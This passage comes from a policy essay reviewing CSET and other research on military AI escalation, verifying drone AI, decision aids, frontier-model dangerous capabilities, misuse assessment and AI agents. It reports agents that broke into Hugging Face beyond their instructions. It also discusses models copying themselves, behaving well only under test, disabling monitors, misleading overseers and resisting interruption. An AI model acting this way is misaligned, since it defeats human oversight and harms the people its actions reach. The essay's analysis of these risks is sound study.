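RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests a partial solution, which is to discuss topics that transfer little technical knowledge. Officials could compare risk-management frameworks, discuss "red lines" beyond which a system's behaviour would cause more concern, or share lessons about running a safety institute. Even some of these talks could speed up Chinese AI, because better safety can let developers move faster. According to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing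 Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), from GCSP, a security-policy centre in Geneva, the major powers are beginning to agree about the most catastrophic risks. Imbrie and Kania hoped for this sort of common ground, but it is much easier for a government to agree that a danger exists than to change its weapons.

### From a technical fault to a wider war

CSET's *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* (2023), by Hoffman and Kim, distinguishes three ways a fault could make a crisis worse. They differ in what a government's leaders intend.

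| Route | How AI contributes | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental escalation | An operation that uses AI, or interferes with a rival's AI, has effects nobody foresaw | A cyberattack on one radar spreads to the network that warns of nuclear attack |
| Inadvertent escalation | An insecure, badly trained or misapplied system gives leaders false information | Software reports an exercise as an invasion, and a government moves troops in what it considers self-defence |
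| Deliberate escalation | Leaders discover that somebody has compromised a system and doubt that their forces will survive or work | A government fires its missiles now because it fears they will fail next week |

The danger grows if both sides use such systems. Suppose a false alarm leads one side to raise its readiness, the other side's software reports this as a threat, and that side raises its readiness too. If each step has a 0.9 probability of provoking another, the chain will average ten steps. If officials stop to question each alarm and this lowers the probability to 0.5, the average falls to two, even though the software is no more accurate.

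Officials may lack the time and knowledge to question an alarm. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, gives the example of Chinese exercises near Taiwan, which observers could read as political signalling, coercion, deterrence or preparation for war. Warnings often arrive before anyone understands them, and faster warning systems may lengthen that delay.

Hoffman and Kim see a dilemma. Leaders want AI to reduce their uncertainty about the battlefield and the enemy, but relying on it creates new uncertainty about when it will fail and with what results. Better engineering helps only to a limited extent, because making a model more robust often makes it worse at something else.

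They therefore advise armed forces to use AI for narrow questions, let people interpret an enemy's intentions, and consider keeping AI out of some areas altogether. They also recommend that senior leaders help test the systems they will rely on, so that they can recognise a failure. They say the United States should explain its safeguards, work with other countries on technical ones, and limit attacks on rivals' AI systems where these could cause escalation. Lohn had already urged similar restraint.

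Hoffman and Kim reason from scenarios, so they cannot say how likely those scenarios are. The false Soviet alarm of 1983 is the closest well-known precedent, and it shows that such faults occur and that one doubtful officer can stop them from escalating. Their advice to leave judgements about intentions to humans is well founded because that is the step at which a false reading becomes a decision. Their advice about restraint is harder to put into practice because a rival would have little way of knowing that its software had not been attacked.

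### Checking a rival's weapons

Governments would find it easier to accept limits on military AI if they could check that others were following them. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, defines verification as determining whether countries' AI systems comply with their treaty obligations. It differs from assurance, because a drone could comply with a treaty and still be unreliable. Mittelsteadt focuses on machines such as drones, and asks whether a machine contains AI and what the AI can control.

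Mittelsteadt argues that an inspector could check whether AI can fire a drone's weapons without seeing all the drone's software. Full access might reveal a hidden program that gives the order, but no government is likely to allow it, and the software might be too complicated to understand anyway. A drone consists of many connected subsystems, so the inspector needs access only to the relevant ones. The weapons release would be in an open "verification zone". The operating system, navigation and fuel management could stay in closed "quarantine zones", which inspectors would assume contain AI.

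The inspector then traces the commands that reach the weapons release. If any can come from a closed zone, AI might be sending them, so the drone fails the inspection. A checkpoint between the zones can block such commands, and because all commands must pass through it, the inspector may need to read only a short, simple program.

Governments could also agree to hardware inspections. Inspectors would look for the specialised chips that AI systems increasingly use. But ordinary processors can also run AI, though often more slowly, and may be enough for a small drone.

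Software can change the day after an inspection. To detect this, Mittelsteadt suggests cryptographic hashing, which converts a program of any length into a short string. The common SHA-256 method turns the Book of Genesis into 64 characters. Changing one letter of the text would produce a completely different string, and nobody could reconstruct the text from the string. An inspector could therefore store a string for the drone's code without learning any secrets, and compare it with a new one later. However, a legitimate update would also change the string, so a country that updated its open zones every week would need new inspections every week.

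Mittelsteadt presents these methods as a starting point for engineers and says that cheating would remain possible. He adopts arms-control negotiator Paul Nitze's standard that a country should be able to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. He also expects some uncertainty about being caught to discourage cheating. An article in War on the Rocks, an online security publication, is less hopeful, arguing that verification problems in AI make one another worse. More inspection may expose valuable secrets, while protecting those secrets leaves doubts that domestic opponents of an agreement can use to demand still more inspection. Mittelsteadt's closed zones reduce this conflict but do not end it, since somebody has to design them and convince the other side that nothing in them matters.

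The inspection would also not show whether a person's approval of a target is meaningful, because that depends on how people use the software that advises them. One of Mittelsteadt's checkpoints would let a navigation AI send targeting coordinates to the weapon but block the AI from sending the order to fire. A drone built this way could pass even if software proposed every target and a person approved each one within seconds.

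### What military decision aids do

A decision support system collects and analyses information for a person who makes the decision. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) is a guide to such systems for officers at the operational level of war, who coordinate units, supplies and artillery. It does not cover software that directly steers a missile or a swarm of drones.

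| Task | Examples |
|---|---|
| Awareness | Mapping friendly and enemy forces; spotting unusual ship movements |
| Planning and execution | Matching weapons to targets; planning resupply; proposing and criticising courses of action |
| Prediction | War-gaming; forecasting uprisings or the outcome of a battle |

Some aids do a single job, such as finding a sniper's blind spots in an image. Others are broader, such as the Maven Smart System, which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps has used to support its artillery. The software draws on many kinds of sensor, helps soldiers identify and choose targets, and then sends strike requests through the chain of command for approval.

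Armed forces used unreliable aids long before modern AI. Few models of battles or campaigns have been adequately validated, except those based on physics, but officers still use them to organise their thinking and challenge their assumptions. Hopes for AI are higher. One Russian text in the guide predicts that AI will remove uncertainty from assessing situations and eliminate the human factor from military decisions.

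### When a commander should use one

Probasco and her co-authors advise commanders to examine an AI system's scope, its data and how people will work with it.

*Scope* is what the system is for and where it works. Models that had predicted shopping and traffic well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. A model trained to find flooded buildings in pictures of Houston may do badly in Russia or Germany. ARI adds that a targeting algorithm in a new setting can be wrong with high confidence, and that operators cannot be relied on to notice in time.

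Predictions need particular care unless they rest on well-understood physical laws. A computer can predict where a ballistic missile will land. Weather also follows physical laws, and forecasters have plenty of data, but they can predict it reliably only about a week ahead. Human decisions are much harder to predict, and some uncertainty about them will always remain. Similarly, someone who tosses a fair coin often enough will learn that heads come up half the time but still can't predict the next toss.

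Flexible systems can also be used outside their intended scope. A language model that summarises reports for a trained intelligence officer could mislead a senior commander who does not know enough to spot its mistakes. Some companies have demonstrated all-purpose assistants that identify enemy units, propose plans and send commands to a vehicle. Probasco and colleagues worry that people will treat such a system as a companion and unknowingly ask it to do things nobody has tested.

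*Data* must support the system's conclusions. Simulated data can help with tanks and missiles, whose mechanics engineers understand and can test, but not with most social and political questions. Real data can be lopsided because one sensor may flood the system with reports from a single area, and some enemies hide or deceive better than others. Data on the event that matters may also be scarce. An analyst can collect millions of social media posts, but a model can learn what comes before an uprising from at most a few hundred examples.

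*Human-machine interaction* covers both the operator and the organisation. Language models may invent reasons for their recommendations that fit what the user expects, which can make wrong advice more persuasive. Organisations may cut the staff who check a decision aid because it is easy to use. The Navy's use of its Close-In Weapon System, a gun that defends ships against missiles, is a better example. The gun can fire by itself, but crews enable that setting only under strict conditions and according to a well-known procedure.

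The guide recommends that commanders:

- decide when, where and in what circumstances their units may use an aid, and be able to withdraw it;
- train operators, with formal examinations for those involved in lethal decisions;
- certify units frequently;
- appoint a "responsible AI officer" comparable to a safety officer;
- record incidents in a central repository.

Probasco and her co-authors also want the armed forces to publish some incident reports, partly because this could help governments communicate when an AI failure looks like an act of aggression. Such communication would interrupt the chain of alarms that worried Hoffman and Kim.

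### An invented case

Suppose a company offers an aid called Lantern to a commander who is defending a wooded valley in winter. Lantern searches drone and radar data for enemy artillery. It also predicts, in a chat window, whether the enemy will attack within two days. The company trained the artillery finder in desert exercises.

Finding artillery is a clear task, but the setting has changed, so the commander orders a trial in the valley. Nine out of ten reports were right in the desert, but only six out of ten are right in the valley, so 80 out of 200 reports will be wrong instead of 20. The attack forecast has a more basic problem of scope, because it depends on what an enemy general decides.

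The data also have gaps, because most of the drones fly over the northern half of the valley. Lantern will therefore report few guns in the south however many are there. The company says its forecast recognised 13 of 14 past offensives, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 66 percent to nearly 100. Even an excellent detection rate would not make the warnings credible. Suppose the enemy attacks on 10 days in 1,000, and Lantern warns of nine of those attacks but also gives a false warning on one quiet day in ten. It will give nine true warnings and 99 false ones, so only one warning in 12 will be right.

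An analyst needs ten minutes to check an artillery report against another source, and the guns move after three hours. Twelve analysts can check 216 reports in that time, enough to cover all 200. But headquarters bought Lantern so that it could cut the team to four, who can check only 72. The other 128 reports would go unchecked, and about 51 of them would be wrong.

The commander should therefore approve the artillery finder only in the north, keep all 12 analysts, require a second source before any strike, and repeat the trial when the snow melts. She should switch off the forecast. The guide has been useful so far, but it doesn't include a limit on wrong strikes. If her analysts miss one error in ten, eight of the 200 reports will still lead to shells landing in the wrong place, perhaps on a farm.

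### Aids in use

Lantern's chat window is plausible. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that U.S. troops were using chatbot-style tools for intelligence analysis on deployment. CSET notes that the article highlighted its work. Kahn and her co-authors wrote that decision aids played a part in the 2026 war against Iran.

*AI Decision Support Systems*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, also refers to the use in Iran. It argues that policymakers have neglected these aids because they assume that having a person make the final choice preserves human judgement. In IAPS's view, the software has already shaped the options before that person sees them. Lantern's commander would have this problem in the south of the valley. With few reports to judge there, no analyst would reject a bad one, and the commander might conclude that the enemy had no guns.

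CSET's guide warns about unbalanced data and overstretched staff, but it assumes that a commander has enough time and authority to run trials, qualify operators and refuse a tool. IAPS's criticism is strongest when the commander lacks that time or authority, for example because headquarters has already cut the team.

### Trust and military advantage

Safety work needs support inside the armed forces, and CSET's researchers often argue that it helps win wars. A commander answers for the results of an attack, so she will not rely on a system she cannot trust. If her staff must check everything it produces, she loses the speed that justified buying it. An enemy can also exploit an unreliable system. A CSET study of U.S. military investments in autonomy and AI accordingly calls reliable, trustworthy and resilient systems critical to lasting advantage.

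Konaev, Chahal and their colleagues applied this reasoning to teams of people and machines, and found that few of the Pentagon's research projects on autonomy and AI mentioned trust. More trust is not always better. Lantern's analysts, for example, ought to trust it more in the north than in the south, and more in the desert than in the valley. If researchers measured only whether soldiers accepted the software's advice, they would count blind acceptance as success.

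In 2020 the Defense Department adopted its own five principles for trustworthy AI, under which military systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Reliable" systems have well-defined uses and are tested within them, which is similar to the guide's advice on scope. "Governable" systems let people detect unintended consequences and switch off a system that misbehaves, which is close to CSET's idea of assurance. However, the principles are too general to show engineers what to build. In earlier work for CSET, Probasco argued that the department should largely adopt the vocabulary of NIST's risk framework instead of developing separate definitions, so that soldiers, engineers and contractors would use terms in the same way.

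Commanders' trust in a system does not always match its reliability, so the claim that they will not use what they cannot trust is only partly true. Officers have used campaign models for decades without good evidence that the models are accurate, and Patriot crews trusted their system more than it deserved. A military that wants safety therefore has to measure reliability directly. A better argument for reliability is that unreliable systems produce poor results. An army that shells empty woods wastes ammunition whether or not its officers trust the software.

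### Whose safety counts

An argument based on effectiveness gives most weight to failures that hurt one's own side. In the Lantern example, eight mistaken strikes remain. The army has strong reason to investigate if the shells hit friendly troops, but if they hit a farm, the family who lives there suffers the harm and the army may never learn of the mistake. An aid could therefore become more useful to its owner without becoming any safer for civilians.

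In their defence, CSET's authors do not argue only from effectiveness. Probasco and her co-authors call people the last line of defence for compliance with the law of war, which protects civilians, and they hope that publishing incident reports will prevent harm to civilians. But none of the three criteria specifically addresses such harm. The guide's appendix of current systems includes the Gospel and Lavender, which Israel's armed forces used in selecting targets in Gaza, and quotes a description of them as technical tools for organising intelligence. It does not discuss who died in the resulting strikes. A commander could easily fill the gap in the criteria by adding a question about the people near a target to the questions about scope.

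Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, make a broader objection in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They argue that AI companies and organisations concerned with "AI safety" have taken over the language of safety engineering and stripped it of its meaning, making it easier to approve unsafe military systems.

In their account, safety engineering begins with a decision about how much risk a society will accept. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought experts in a democracy should calculate risks and leave decisions about them to others. Engineers then make a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular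 setting. Industry expresses the required performance in safety integrity levels. A safety function at the lowest level may fail up to 10 percent of the times it is needed, and one at the highest level no more than 0.01 percent.

Khlaaf and Myers West contend that AI developers have replaced this process with general tests of what a model can do and whether it follows people's intentions. An aviation regulator certifies a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, not vehicles in general. Similarly, good scores on puzzles are little evidence that a model can help to choose targets. Khlaaf and Myers West see the supposed race with China as the excuse for these shortcuts, which they fear will weaken American forces.

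The critics agree with CSET that safety serves effectiveness, noting that engineers first developed the traditional idea of safety to make critical and defence systems perform. Their charge that models are tested in the abstract does not fit the 2025 guide, which tells commanders to define a system's use and test it in the conditions where they will use it. The objection does apply to how many wrong strikes are acceptable. The guide leaves that number to Lantern's commander, and nobody outside the army has any say in it.

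A defender could reply that the law of war already asks commanders to weigh expected harm to civilians against military advantage, case by case, without a fixed limit. That is a good answer for a single strike but a weaker one for software that recommends thousands, because each strike may look acceptable even though no legislature would have approved the total error rate.

It would also be hard to prove that a system meets a numerical limit. By the statistical rule used earlier for testing, showing a failure rate below 0.01 percent takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, for one version of a system in one set of conditions. No army could run that many in wartime conditions such as a snowy valley. Traditional standards would therefore keep machine learning out of many critical roles. Supporters of machine learning object that the alternative is a tired human analyst who may do worse,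 but Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a standard because machines fail in different and less predictable ways. For targeting, their caution seems right, since a fault in shared software can recur at every headquarters that uses it, while one analyst's mistakes stay local.

They are less convincing when they dismiss worries about autonomous models as speculation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 went well beyond what anyone had asked of them. A test designed around a system's intended use, as both CSET's guide and traditional engineering recommend, might not have covered such behavior.

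## Frontier models, dangerous capabilities and misuse

General-purpose models are harder to test than drones or radars because they have no single intended use. The same language model can translate a contract, write software or answer questions about chemistry. Its testers must measure how often it fails at a task, as they would for a stop-sign classifier, but they must also find out what a determined user could make it do, including things its developer never considered.

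The second kind of test needs different statistics. Suppose a model gives useful help with a computer break-in on 1 percent of attempts. If the attempts are independent, a user who tries 100 times has about a 63 percent chance of at least one useful answer, even though the model would be worthless as a product. This helps the user only if he can recognise the useful answer. A hacker can run the code and see whether it works, while a novice trying to make a poison may not know which recipe is right. A test that finds no dangerous ability also proves little, because a better prompt, extra software or further training might bring out one the testers missed.

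### What the 2023 roundtable expected

In July 2023, CSET and Google DeepMind held a virtual roundtable on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Toner, Ji and colleagues (2023) reported the discussion that October in *Skating to Where the Puck is Going*. They thought the speed of research and people's ability to adapt one system to many uses were especially hard for policymakers to deal with. The themes they reported did not necessarily reflect the views of CSET or Google DeepMind. *Exploring Risks at the AI Research Frontier* (2023), from PNNL, a U.S. government laboratory that took part, names ten participants, including three from Google DeepMind and one from Microsoft.

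The participants broadly agreed that much more capable systems were likely within a few years. CSET listed five ways developers were extending their models.

| Extension | Meaning | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodality | Handling images or sound as well as text | Agents can operate a computer from what appears on its screen |
| Tool use | Operating other software | Agents browse the web and write and run code |
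| Reasoning and planning | Working through longer problems | GPT-5.6 Sol could complete some tasks that take experts hours |
| Memory | Keeping and using more information | Products can keep notes between conversations, but a model's parameters normally stay fixed after release |
| Interaction between systems | Models working with other models | The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 acted as a group |

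All five have arrived, though memory is perhaps the least complete. The roundtable deserves only modest credit for the forecast, since developers were already working on all five. Tool use came quickly, with Scientific American dating the public test of Anthropic's "computer use" feature to October 2024, a year after the report.

The extensions add the most risk when they are combined. A chatbot that writes a convincing false invoice still needs a person to send it and deal with the reply. The same model could run the whole fraud if it had an email account, a record of earlier messages and the ability to plan.

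### Capabilities of concern

AI companies had begun to test their models for dangerous capabilities, and the roundtable report lists six kinds. Most could do harm either because a person directs the model or because the model acts in a way that nobody wanted.

| Capability | Harm with a malicious user | Harm without one |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication, or gaining resources and making copies of itself | A criminal releases a hacking tool that spreads | Operators stop one copy while others keep running |
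| Knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | A terrorist gets expert advice | Little by itself |
| Offensive cyber operations | A thief breaks into a bank | An agent breaks into a system to finish its task |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving people | A fraudster reaches thousands of victims | A model misleads its overseers |
| Long-term planning and error correction | An unskilled person manages a complicated crime | A system pursues a wrong goal instead of getting stuck |
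| Awareness of its own testing and deployment | Little by itself | A model behaves well only in tests |

The last capability includes evaluation awareness, which researchers later measured, and it weakens tests for the other five. CSET called the companies' evaluations a productive first step that could, at best, give an early indication of some risks.

Several participants thought that governments left too much of the job to industry. The report proposes that governments acquire enough expertise to run evaluations themselves, and that they encourage or perhaps require companies to report dangerous capabilities. Governments could also favour well-tested systems when they buy AI, or certify them. CSET's *Summary of “Skating to Where the Puck is Going”* adds that policymakers and developers should consider crisis plans for AI accidents.

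Another proposal was to reduce liability for companies that disclose weaknesses responsibly. PNNL compares this to the U.S. government's "vulnerabilities equities process", which it describes as a way for companies to disclose software flaws without liability. That process mainly decides whether the government will reveal flaws that its own agencies know about, so it is a poor model for company reporting. PNNL also notes that nobody yet knows how to patch an AI system as engineers patch software. A company could therefore disclose a dangerous capability, be protected from lawsuits and still be unable to remove it. Protection should depend on what the company does next, such as withdrawing the model, as well as on the disclosure.

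### Signals that cost something

Outsiders also have to decide whether to believe a company's account of its own caution. CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, by Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Toner, examined this problem in the same month as the roundtable report was published. It borrowed the idea of a costly signal from the study of international relations. CSET defines this as a statement or action for which the sender will suffer a political, reputational or monetary loss if it backs down or breaks its promise.

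Suppose a government wants to award a $50 million contract to a careful AI company. Any company can publish a safety statement for almost nothing, so a statement doesn't show which companies are careful. The government therefore requires six months of independent testing. This costs a careful company $20 million, because it had planned to do most of the testing anyway, but costs a careless one $80 million in delayed sales, so only the careful company will bid. Agreeing to the testing is an informative signal because an insincere company would lose more by sending it than it could gain.

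| Type | How the sender pays | Examples in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Loses standing if it breaks a public commitment | Policy statements; promises to test models |
| Sunk costs | Pays at the start | Licensing requirements; large testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Keeps paying in future | Continuing verification; accounting for chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Pays at the start but may recover the money | Investment in more interpretable models |

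The definition suits the first type better than the second. A government that has built a testing centre has spent the money whether or not it later keeps its word. The centre is still evidence of its intentions, because a government with no interest in testing would probably not have paid for it.

The paper has case studies of military AI, governments' support for "democratic AI", and companies that release language models. CSET warns that signals can be unintentionally costly. American statements about democratic values, for instance, may offend partners who do not share them and invite charges of hypocrisy. Signals can also contradict one another, as OpenAI's did in the third case study.

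OpenAI published a long "system card" with GPT-4 in March 2023, describing the model's dangers and the company's attempts to reduce them. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner saw the card as a signal of commitment to safety, but thought the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it by encouraging competitors to hurry. Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released a similarly capable product. The three researchers saw the delay as a costly signal of restraint, because Anthropic gave up an early lead.

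The evidence for that reading is limited. A delay costs a company only the earnings it forgoes, and outsiders could not know what Anthropic expected to earn. The delay also ended once a competitor had released a comparable product. The delay suggested that Anthropic did not want to start a race, but it did not show how the company would behave during one.

Toner was a director of OpenAI's nonprofit board when the paper appeared. According to press reports, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained to her that it criticised OpenAI and praised a rival while federal regulators were investigating the company. She defended it as academic analysis. Senior figures at OpenAI discussed whether she should leave the board. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, and Toner left the board. The board's announcement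 did not mention the paper. The dispute over it was one episode in a wider loss of trust between Altman and several directors.

### Judging how likely misuse is

Criminals rarely signal their intentions, so analysts need other evidence to judge whether they will use AI. *The PPOu Framework*, by Josh Goldstein of CSET and Girish Sastry of OpenAI, proposes three stages of assessment. Goldstein and Sastry were concerned that fragmented methods of assessing the threat might lead people to overestimate or underestimate it. CSET published a shorter version of the paper for policymakers in March 2025.

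*Plausibility* tests check whether a system can do a particular harmful thing, and *performance* tests measure how well it does it. Information about *observed use* shows whether people use the system to do it in the real world. CSET presents these stages as a way to put headlines about AI threats into context. For example, a report that a model wrote a virus in a laboratory belongs to the first stage and does not show how many criminals have one.

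The analyst must first choose a specific behaviour. "Cyber attack" is too broad, because sending a deceptive email and breaking into a network without human help require different abilities.

| Stage | Phishing, or deceptive messages | Break-in by an agent acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Established by early 2025 | Established by the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 |
| Performance | AI can make messages more realistic and personal, and attackers can send more of them | One success does not reveal how often agents would succeed, or against which defences |
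| Observed use | Developers have reported it | The Hugging Face agents attacked a real company, but in an evaluation and without a criminal directing them |

The evidence on phishing shows why the third stage is needed. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) reports that the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to another cause. These figures are evidence against a sudden wave of AI-written phishing, but weaker evidence that AI had no effect, since it may help criminals choose victims or steal more from each one without raising the number of reports.

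By January 2026 the concern had broadened. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), people were increasingly using AI to augment and automate cyber operations, changing their speed, scale and accessibility. Its case study of phishing covers better messages, automated attack infrastructure and the countermeasures AI offers defenders, which also influence the overall effect.

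Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, try to put numbers on such risks. A simple version of the calculation is:

expected loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

Suppose 100 attackers each make 20 attempts, 5 percent succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. The expected loss is $5 million. If AI lets each attacker make 60 attempts, while better filters cut the success rate to 2.5 percent, the expected loss rises to $7.5 million. A performance test that measured only the success rate would have missed this increase, because AI caused it by letting attackers make more attempts.

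The Hugging Face attack is harder to place because no malicious user was involved, although it happened in the real world and so is better evidence than a laboratory demonstration. The framework leaves it out, which is consistent with Goldstein and Sastry's aim of assessing malicious use. An official who consulted only the third stage could therefore conclude that nobody was using agents for such break-ins, while companies were already suffering them.

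### Agents that act for their users

An AI agent needs fewer human decisions to carry out a request, so it can do more for both honest users and criminals. CSET held a workshop on agents in May 2024. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024) describes four characteristics that make a system more "agentic", rather than drawing a line between agents and other systems: it pursues more complex goals, works in more complex environments, plans and adapts independently, and acts directly instead of advising a person. The paper uses examples from hacking to show how more and less agentic systems differ.

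| | Chatbot that advises a hacker | System that wins a staged hacking contest | System that carries out a real intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Answers single questions | Reaches a set target | Follows a broad instruction |
| Environment | A conversation | A simplified network | A live network |
| Planning | Mostly the user's | The system's | The system's, with changes as needed |
| Direct action | None | Inside the contest | On real computers |

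The agents that attacked Hugging Face started in a test and reached a live network. The contests in the middle column are safer than the activity in the last column only while they stay contained. Workshop participants had worried that, without better testing environments, people would discover agents' risks from their actions in the real world, but in this case the test itself caused the harm.

Developers can turn a chatbot into an agent with little more than "scaffolding", ordinary software that sends the model instructions, converts its replies into actions such as opening a web page, and returns the results so that the model can choose its next step. This loop repeats until the agent finishes or gets stuck, and in 2024 agents usually got stuck. When the organisers asked one agent to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch in Washington, it reserved the wrong book at the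 wrong branch.

Small error rates add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will complete 20 independent steps about 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent, the figure rises to 82 percent. Such large gains from modest improvements help explain why agents seemed to become useful quite suddenly. Unreliability had also protected potential victims, because error-prone agents were worse at carrying out crimes.

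Toner and colleagues list accidents first among the risks and misuse second. Agents interact in complicated ways with payment systems, company records and one another, and developers cannot guarantee what an agent built with deep learning will do and cannot always explain what it did. Other concerns include people losing skills they hand over to agents, job losses, and collusion between agents. U.S. competition authorities have already taken notice of simple pricing programs, and more capable agents might coordinate in ways people could not easily observe.

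The workshop concentrated on safeguards outside the model, because training had so far reduced bad behaviour without ruling it out. Some safeguards belong to the system that contains the model, such as records of what the agent did and limits on the tools it can use. Others belong to the wider ecosystem. For example, a bank could refuse any payment from an agent that cannot prove who authorised it. One advantage of ecosystem safeguards is that they do not depend on a careless developer's cooperation.

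Stopping an AI agent partway through a task can do damage. If a user halts one after it has withdrawn money from an account but before it has deposited the money elsewhere, the agent may need to undo its last steps or ask for help. Toner and colleagues therefore want agents to identify irreversible actions in advance and seek approval before taking them. Detailed records of an agent's actions help investigators but threaten the user's privacy, and an agent that asks permission too often saves its user little work.

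The legal discussion concerned who should pay when an AI agent does harm. Suppose a shopkeeper asks an agent to collect overdue bills, and the agent sends customers false threats of arrest. Under negligence law, a court would ask whether the shopkeeper or the developer took reasonable care and could have foreseen the threats. Strict liability would make one of them pay even if both had been careful, though U.S. courts mostly reserve it for abnormally dangerous activities. Agency law might treat the shopkeeper like an employer whose employee had misbehaved. One of the report's authors favours that comparison and another has reservations about it.

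Some legal rules depend on what a party knew or intended. If a court decides that an AI agent has no state of mind, there may be no one to hold liable, and harmed customers may get nothing. Workshop participants noted that courts already attribute mental states to corporations, so they could do the same for agents without treating them as people. Liability need not slow the technology. When the law made credit card companies responsible for fraud, they invented better security.

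### Taking a proposed law apart

By 2023 companies, academics and legislators were proposing rules for frontier models, though CSET judged that none of the proposals was yet "shovel-ready". In *AI Governance at the Frontier*, Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025) examined five of them without judging which was best. They identified why each proposal would govern AI, what it would govern, who would govern it and how, and then asked what had to be true for the proposal to work.

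All five proposals depend on risk-management frameworks, on companies disclosing information about development, and on developers, users and governments sharing it. There is much less agreement about technical methods such as marking AI-generated content or preventing the theft of models. Narayanan and colleagues advise policymakers to invest in the conditions all five share, because that work will be useful whichever proposal is adopted.

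Their most revealing case is SB-1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from weapons as well as cyberattacks on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. The table lists some of the bill's main provisions and the conditions they depended on.

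| Provision | What has to be true | How well it holds |
|---|---|---|
| The bill covers models above a computing threshold | Computing power is a fair guide to danger | Roughly, for the rare disasters in the bill; poorly for everyday harms |
| Auditors check compliance | Competent, independent auditors exist and get access | Doubtful, since auditors may lack independence and clear standards |
| Developers can trace harm to their models | Investigators can find the cause | Methods are immature |
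| Providers of computing power watch for customers training covered models | Providers can recognise such training | Requires monitoring that is not fully developed |
| Developers can shut a model down completely | Developers control the copies that matter | Good for a model on their own computers, poor for a copy that has escaped |

Of the five proposals, only SB-1047 assumed a "kill switch". The final bill's definition of a full shutdown covered only the copies that a developer controlled. This made the duty achievable, but it left out stolen copies and those that the developer had published for anyone to download. The switch therefore depended on another assumption, that developers could keep their models from leaking. It would also have depended on the model being unable to copy itself elsewhere, and self-copying was the first capability on the roundtable's list.

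Narayanan and colleagues recognise that such assumptions depend on one another but leave a full analysis for later work. Without that analysis, a legislator going through the table one row at a time might approve the shutdown provision because companies can already switch off their own computers, even though the provision's value in an emergency would depend on security measures required elsewhere in the bill.

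### Does a human adversary explain the attention to misuse?

Misuse fits a security perspective because hackers and terrorists have intentions, and governments already have police forces and intelligence agencies to deal with them. A model that does harm by itself has no headquarters to watch or government to deter. CSET's authors might have given more attention to misuse because their readers knew what to do about it.

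Two of these publications support this explanation. Goldstein and Sastry built their framework specifically for malicious use, although its stages would work equally well for a model that evades its operators. For example, testers could ask whether a model can disable its monitor, how often it succeeds, and whether it does so in ordinary use. The 2025 analysis of governance proposals by Narayanan and colleagues is stronger evidence because they were interpreting other people's fears. Most of the proposals include warnings of catastrophe, which the researchers think probably reflect concern about AI making malicious actors more capable.

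That is a good explanation of the senators' framework, which concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it leaves out part of the other proposals. SB-1047's definition of critical harm included crimes by a model acting without human oversight. OpenAI's proposal involved tests for "power-seeking", and the academic one called for developers to assess whether they could control their models. Narayanan and colleagues summarize all of this accurately, but they interpret SB-1047's kill switch as a sign of how much computing power mattered to the bill's drafters, and do not discuss what sort of model might need one.

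The two workshop reports, by contrast, give more weight to dangers other than misuse. Half of the roundtable's capabilities of concern, including replication and awareness of testing, are worrying mainly because of what a model might do without a malicious user. The agents report puts accidents before misuse and makes control an objective in its own right. Both reports drew on outside experts, including Chris Painter, whose organisation tested models for autonomous abilities, and this may explain part of the difference. *Decoding Intentions* fits neither pattern because its main concern is that a government or company will misread another's intentions.

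Security institutions also did not always concentrate on human adversaries. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from CSIS, another Washington institute, describes losing control of frontier AI as a prominent example of misalignment. The UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023) covers misuse and loss of control under separate headings.

Available evidence and expertise probably matter as much as the adversary. Biologists can judge whether a model's advice on pathogens is sound, and police can count frauds, but in 2023 there were few cases of models escaping control to study. Misuse could also crowd out other subjects when officials turned broad instructions into practical guidance. A presidential memorandum asked for guidance on testing and managing risks to safety, security and trustworthiness, and NIST responded with a draft on misuse, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use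 Foundation Models* (2025), with appendices on chemical, biological and cyber threats.

CSET's report on AI agents covers harm without an adversary, but mostly as accidents. It recommends that users be able to interrupt an agent and undo its actions, which is the right remedy for a mistake such as reserving the wrong book. It does not consider an agent that tries to avoid interruption. Useful precautions against such an agent would be closer to those a bank takes against a dishonest employee who knows where the cameras are.

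## Loss of control and automated AI research

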